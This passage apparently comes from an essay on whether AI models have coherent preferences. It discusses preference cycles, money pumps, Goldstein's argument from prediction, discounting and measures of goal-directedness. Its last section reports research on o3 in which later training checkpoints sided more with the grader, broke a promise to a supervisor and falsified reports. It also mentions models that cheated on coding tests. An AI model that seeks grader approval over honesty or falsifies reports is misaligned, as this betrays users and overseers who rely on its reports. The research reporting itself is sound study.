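Random answers score 58.7% on the first measure because 20 coin tosses seldom split exactly ten to ten. If the logarithms are to base ten, the cycle rates are about 2.5% for GPT-4o and 33% for random answers. Mazeika and colleagues report that the cycle rate falls below 1% for the largest models. The utilities also predicted choices more accurately for more capable models. This accuracy had a correlation of 0.756 with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

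The first measure is used as a stand-in for completeness, but it measures how decisive a model is. An agent that is indifferent between all options has complete preferences, yet it would score no better than one choosing at random. The test also can't distinguish indifference from a preferential gap, because the model has to pick A or B either way.

### Are the remaining cycles noise?

Under the formula above, a model picks x more than half the time exactly when μ(x) is greater than μ(y), so its true majority preferences can't form a cycle. An observed cycle must therefore come from too few answers or from a pattern the formula doesn't capture.

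We can tell these explanations apart by collecting more answers. Suppose one agent ranks A above B and B above C, and picks the higher-ranked of any two options 60% of the time. A second agent has a stable cycle and picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 60% of the time. If we take each agent's majority answer for each pair, the chance of seeing a cycle is as follows.

| Agent | 20 answers per pair | 200 answers per pair |
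|---|---|---|
| Noisy but transitive | 8.5% | Less than 0.2% |
| Noisy and circular | 43% | 99% |

With 20 answers, both agents produce cycles fairly often, but with 200 they are easy to tell apart. A low overall cycle rate therefore shows that a model's preferences are mostly transitive, but it doesn't show whether any of the few remaining cycles would persist, and one persistent cycle would be enough for someone to exploit the model.

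### Changing the order and the wording

Some models keep choosing the same letter when the options swap places. When GPT-4o had no clear favourite, it tended to answer A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B. In one example, GPT-4o had to choose between a car and $3,000, and it answered A whichever came first. It chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000.

Mazeika and colleagues interpret this habit as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't allow a tie. They count such cases as an even split, which makes the estimated utilities fit the other choices better. The habit might also reflect a gap in GPT-4o's preferences, in which case the model might keep answering A if the money rose slightly, say to $3,100.

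Averaging over both orders is reasonable for estimating utilities, but a user or trader usually presents the options in only one order, and whoever chooses that order can decide the result of every close comparison. A model that always answers A is coherent if we count an option's position as part of the outcome, but few users would want a model to prefer options by position.

The researchers also translated the questions into seven languages, changed the punctuation and phrasing, relabelled the options and placed the questions inside long software engineering tasks. The utilities of GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini stayed strongly correlated across these changes. This is good evidence that the broad ranking doesn't depend on one particular wording.

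Utilities measured before and after rewording can be highly correlated even when many outcomes of similar value swap places. Suppose utilities have a standard deviation of 1, and rewording adds an independent random change to each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The old and new utilities have a correlation of about 0.98, but two outcomes whose old utilities differ by 0.1 will swap places about 36% of the time.

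Adding detail to an option is different from rewording it. "You receive a kayak" is a class of outcomes that includes trajectories in which the kayak leaks and others in which the model has no body and can't use it. Its value depends on how the model weights them. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that models can start from different assumptions about the world. For example, a model that believes cancer has already been cured may not value news of a cure highly. If the other option in a question changes what a model assumes about the kayak, the weights change too, and an apparent cycle in its preferences may not be a mistake.

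### Testing expected utility

To test whether models' choices fit expected utility theory, the researchers asked models to compare ordinary outcomes with lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $0. They estimated each lottery's utility from these choices and compared it with the average utility of its prizes. The gap was smaller in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.874 between gap size and MMLU score. It also shrank with capability when models had to judge the probabilities themselves, as with the result of an election.

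The researchers inferred the distances between utilities from how reliably a model picks one outcome over another, rather than from preferences between lotteries, as in the example of the three holidays. A model with perfectly coherent preferences and no noise would always pick the better option, however small the difference, so its answers about ordinary outcomes would reveal only their order. The test therefore checks together whether the model satisfies the axioms and whether how reliably it chooses reflects differences in utility.

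### Goldstein's argument from prediction

The philosopher Simon Goldstein thinks that language models have a deeper problem. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that a system that chooses answers by predicting the next word must have intransitive preferences. Suppose a model treats several rankings of A, B and C as possible continuations, with these probabilities:

| Ranking, best first | Probability |
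|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

The rankings that put A before B have a total probability of 0.6, as do those that put B before C and those that put C before A. A model that always gives the most probable answer will therefore choose A over B, B over C and C over A. This is the same structure as in the company board example, with rankings in place of directors. If the model instead picks each answer independently at random with these probabilities, it will produce a cycle in one direction or the other in 0.6³ + 0.4³ = 28% of sets of three questions.

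Goldstein makes a similar argument about probabilities. Suppose A and B can't both be true, and a model is unsure which of three forecasts to repeat.

| Probability of repeating it | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

The most probable answers are 30% for A, 40% for B and 30% for "A or B". A model that bets at these prices will pay $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if A is true and $40 for a similar ticket on B, and will sell a $100 ticket on "A or B" for $30. It loses $40 whatever happens. A person with the same doubts could average the forecasts and answer 21%, 25% and 46%, which are consistent.

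These examples show that a next-word predictor can be incoherent, but they don't show that it must be. If one ranking has a probability above one half, the most probable answers always follow it. Even if no ranking is that probable, there may be no cycle. Suppose the rankings A, B, C and B, A, C and B, C, A have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The most probable answers then put B first, A second and C third. Random answers don't always allow a cycle either. If every ranking with a nonzero probability puts A and B above C, the model never chooses C over either, so its choices can't form a cycle.

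In *Utility Engineering*, larger models were more decisive and had fewer cycles, which counts against Goldstein's assumption that a model will stay uncertain between many rankings however much computing power goes into its training. A model that predicts words can still give nearly all of its probability to "21%" in the forecasting example, and training that rewards accurate forecasts could push it to do so. Still, GPT-4o's average of 90.3% leaves plenty of randomness in single answers. If a model followed one ranking in 90% of its answers, separate answers about three options would form a cycle 9% of the time.

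Goldstein's argument also applies mainly to separate conversations. Within one conversation, a model can read its earlier answers and make later ones fit them. Goldstein therefore distinguishes the agent of the model, which has to be consistent across conversations, from the agent of the context, which exists only within one. A trader who can open a new conversation for each offer faces the agent of the model, and has a better chance of running a money pump than a trader who must stay in one conversation.

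### From stated choices to action

A model's choice between two sentences has no consequences for it, and it may act differently when it has a task to carry out. The shutdown experiments with POST models also relied on stated choices. To get closer to ordinary behaviour, Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time. These answers were much less consistent than the models' choices between labelled options, and they are still stated choices, since the model only has to name a painting.

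Another of their results suggests that some inconsistency over time may grow with capability. They offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after a delay of between one month and five years. A perfectly consistent agent with a constant rate of impatience would reduce the value it places on a delayed sum by the same proportion for each month of delay. More capable models came closer to hyperbolic discounting, in which the value falls quickly at first and then more slowly. People tend to discount this way too.

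For example, suppose a model divides any sum by 1 + 0.1n, where n is the delay in months. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in six months, which it values at $938. But if both payments are a year later, it values the $1,000 at $455 and the $1,500 at $536, so it prefers to wait. If it used the same formula a year later, it would switch to the $1,000, and a trader could charge it for both decisions. The researchers didn't retest any model later to see whether it would switch. The two decisions conflict if we classify outcomes by payment date, but not if we also include how long the agent has to wait after choosing.

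Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, studied whole policies instead of stated choices. They generated 10,000 small environments, each with ten states and four actions. For half of them they computed a policy that maximised a randomly chosen reward, and for the other half they picked a policy at random. They then trained a program to tell the two kinds of policy apart. If the program assigns an 80% chance that a policy was computed to maximise a reward, the policy's goal-directedness score is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

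The most useful clue was whether the policy stayed in the same state. Policies that maximised reward did this less often and tended to keep more future states within reach. The measure does not require asking about preferences, but it depends on which rewards one considers likely. Xu and Rivera also tried to extend the method to the language model LLaMA-2-7B. Their program learned to tell from the model's internal activity whether fine-tuning had scored every word or only a few, which is very different from measuring whether a model pursues a goal over many steps.

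### What reinforcement learning strengthened in o3

An experiment on OpenAI's o3 gives more direct evidence about which preferences training selects for. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues studied four versions of the model from a single reinforcement learning run, which was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. A model's ordinary work seldom shows whether it prefers helping its users or satisfying its grader, so the researchers gave the models false beliefs under which the two goals conflicted.

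The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, which said that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents that said the reverse. If both copies write code in the style their documents said the grader preferred, the model is responding to the grader. An earlier version of the method described only one party's preference, and it failed because models generalized that preference to the other parties.

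The researchers repeated this for three neutral features of code, such as single or double quotation marks, and for every pair among the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, models from later in training sided more with the grader against each of the other three. Choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. So training hadn't simply made the model more responsive to everyone's wishes.

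They also tested honesty. In one task, a model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and then couldn't finish its work without breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finished tasks | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

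In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The change in belief roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late version's odds by about 68. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

The late version seems to reverse its preference if we classify these outcomes by whether the model keeps its promise, but it mostly prefers approval in both cases if we classify them by whether the grader approves. This fits the argument that reinforcement learning favours strategies that work across many tasks. It doesn't show that a single utility function describes the model, because the experiment varied only a few beliefs on short tasks, and the increase was weaker or uncertain on some of them. The trend also comes from one training run.

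The method gave sensible results on models whose preferences the researchers had chosen, except that a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks, perhaps because the training hadn't fully worked. The researchers also tested two models that had learned to cheat on coding tests during training by Redwood Research. In one test of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's supposed taste rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

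A preference for approval also does not determine how a model behaves when it believes nobody is grading it. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking models to be least reliable in that situation, since there is no approval to pursue.
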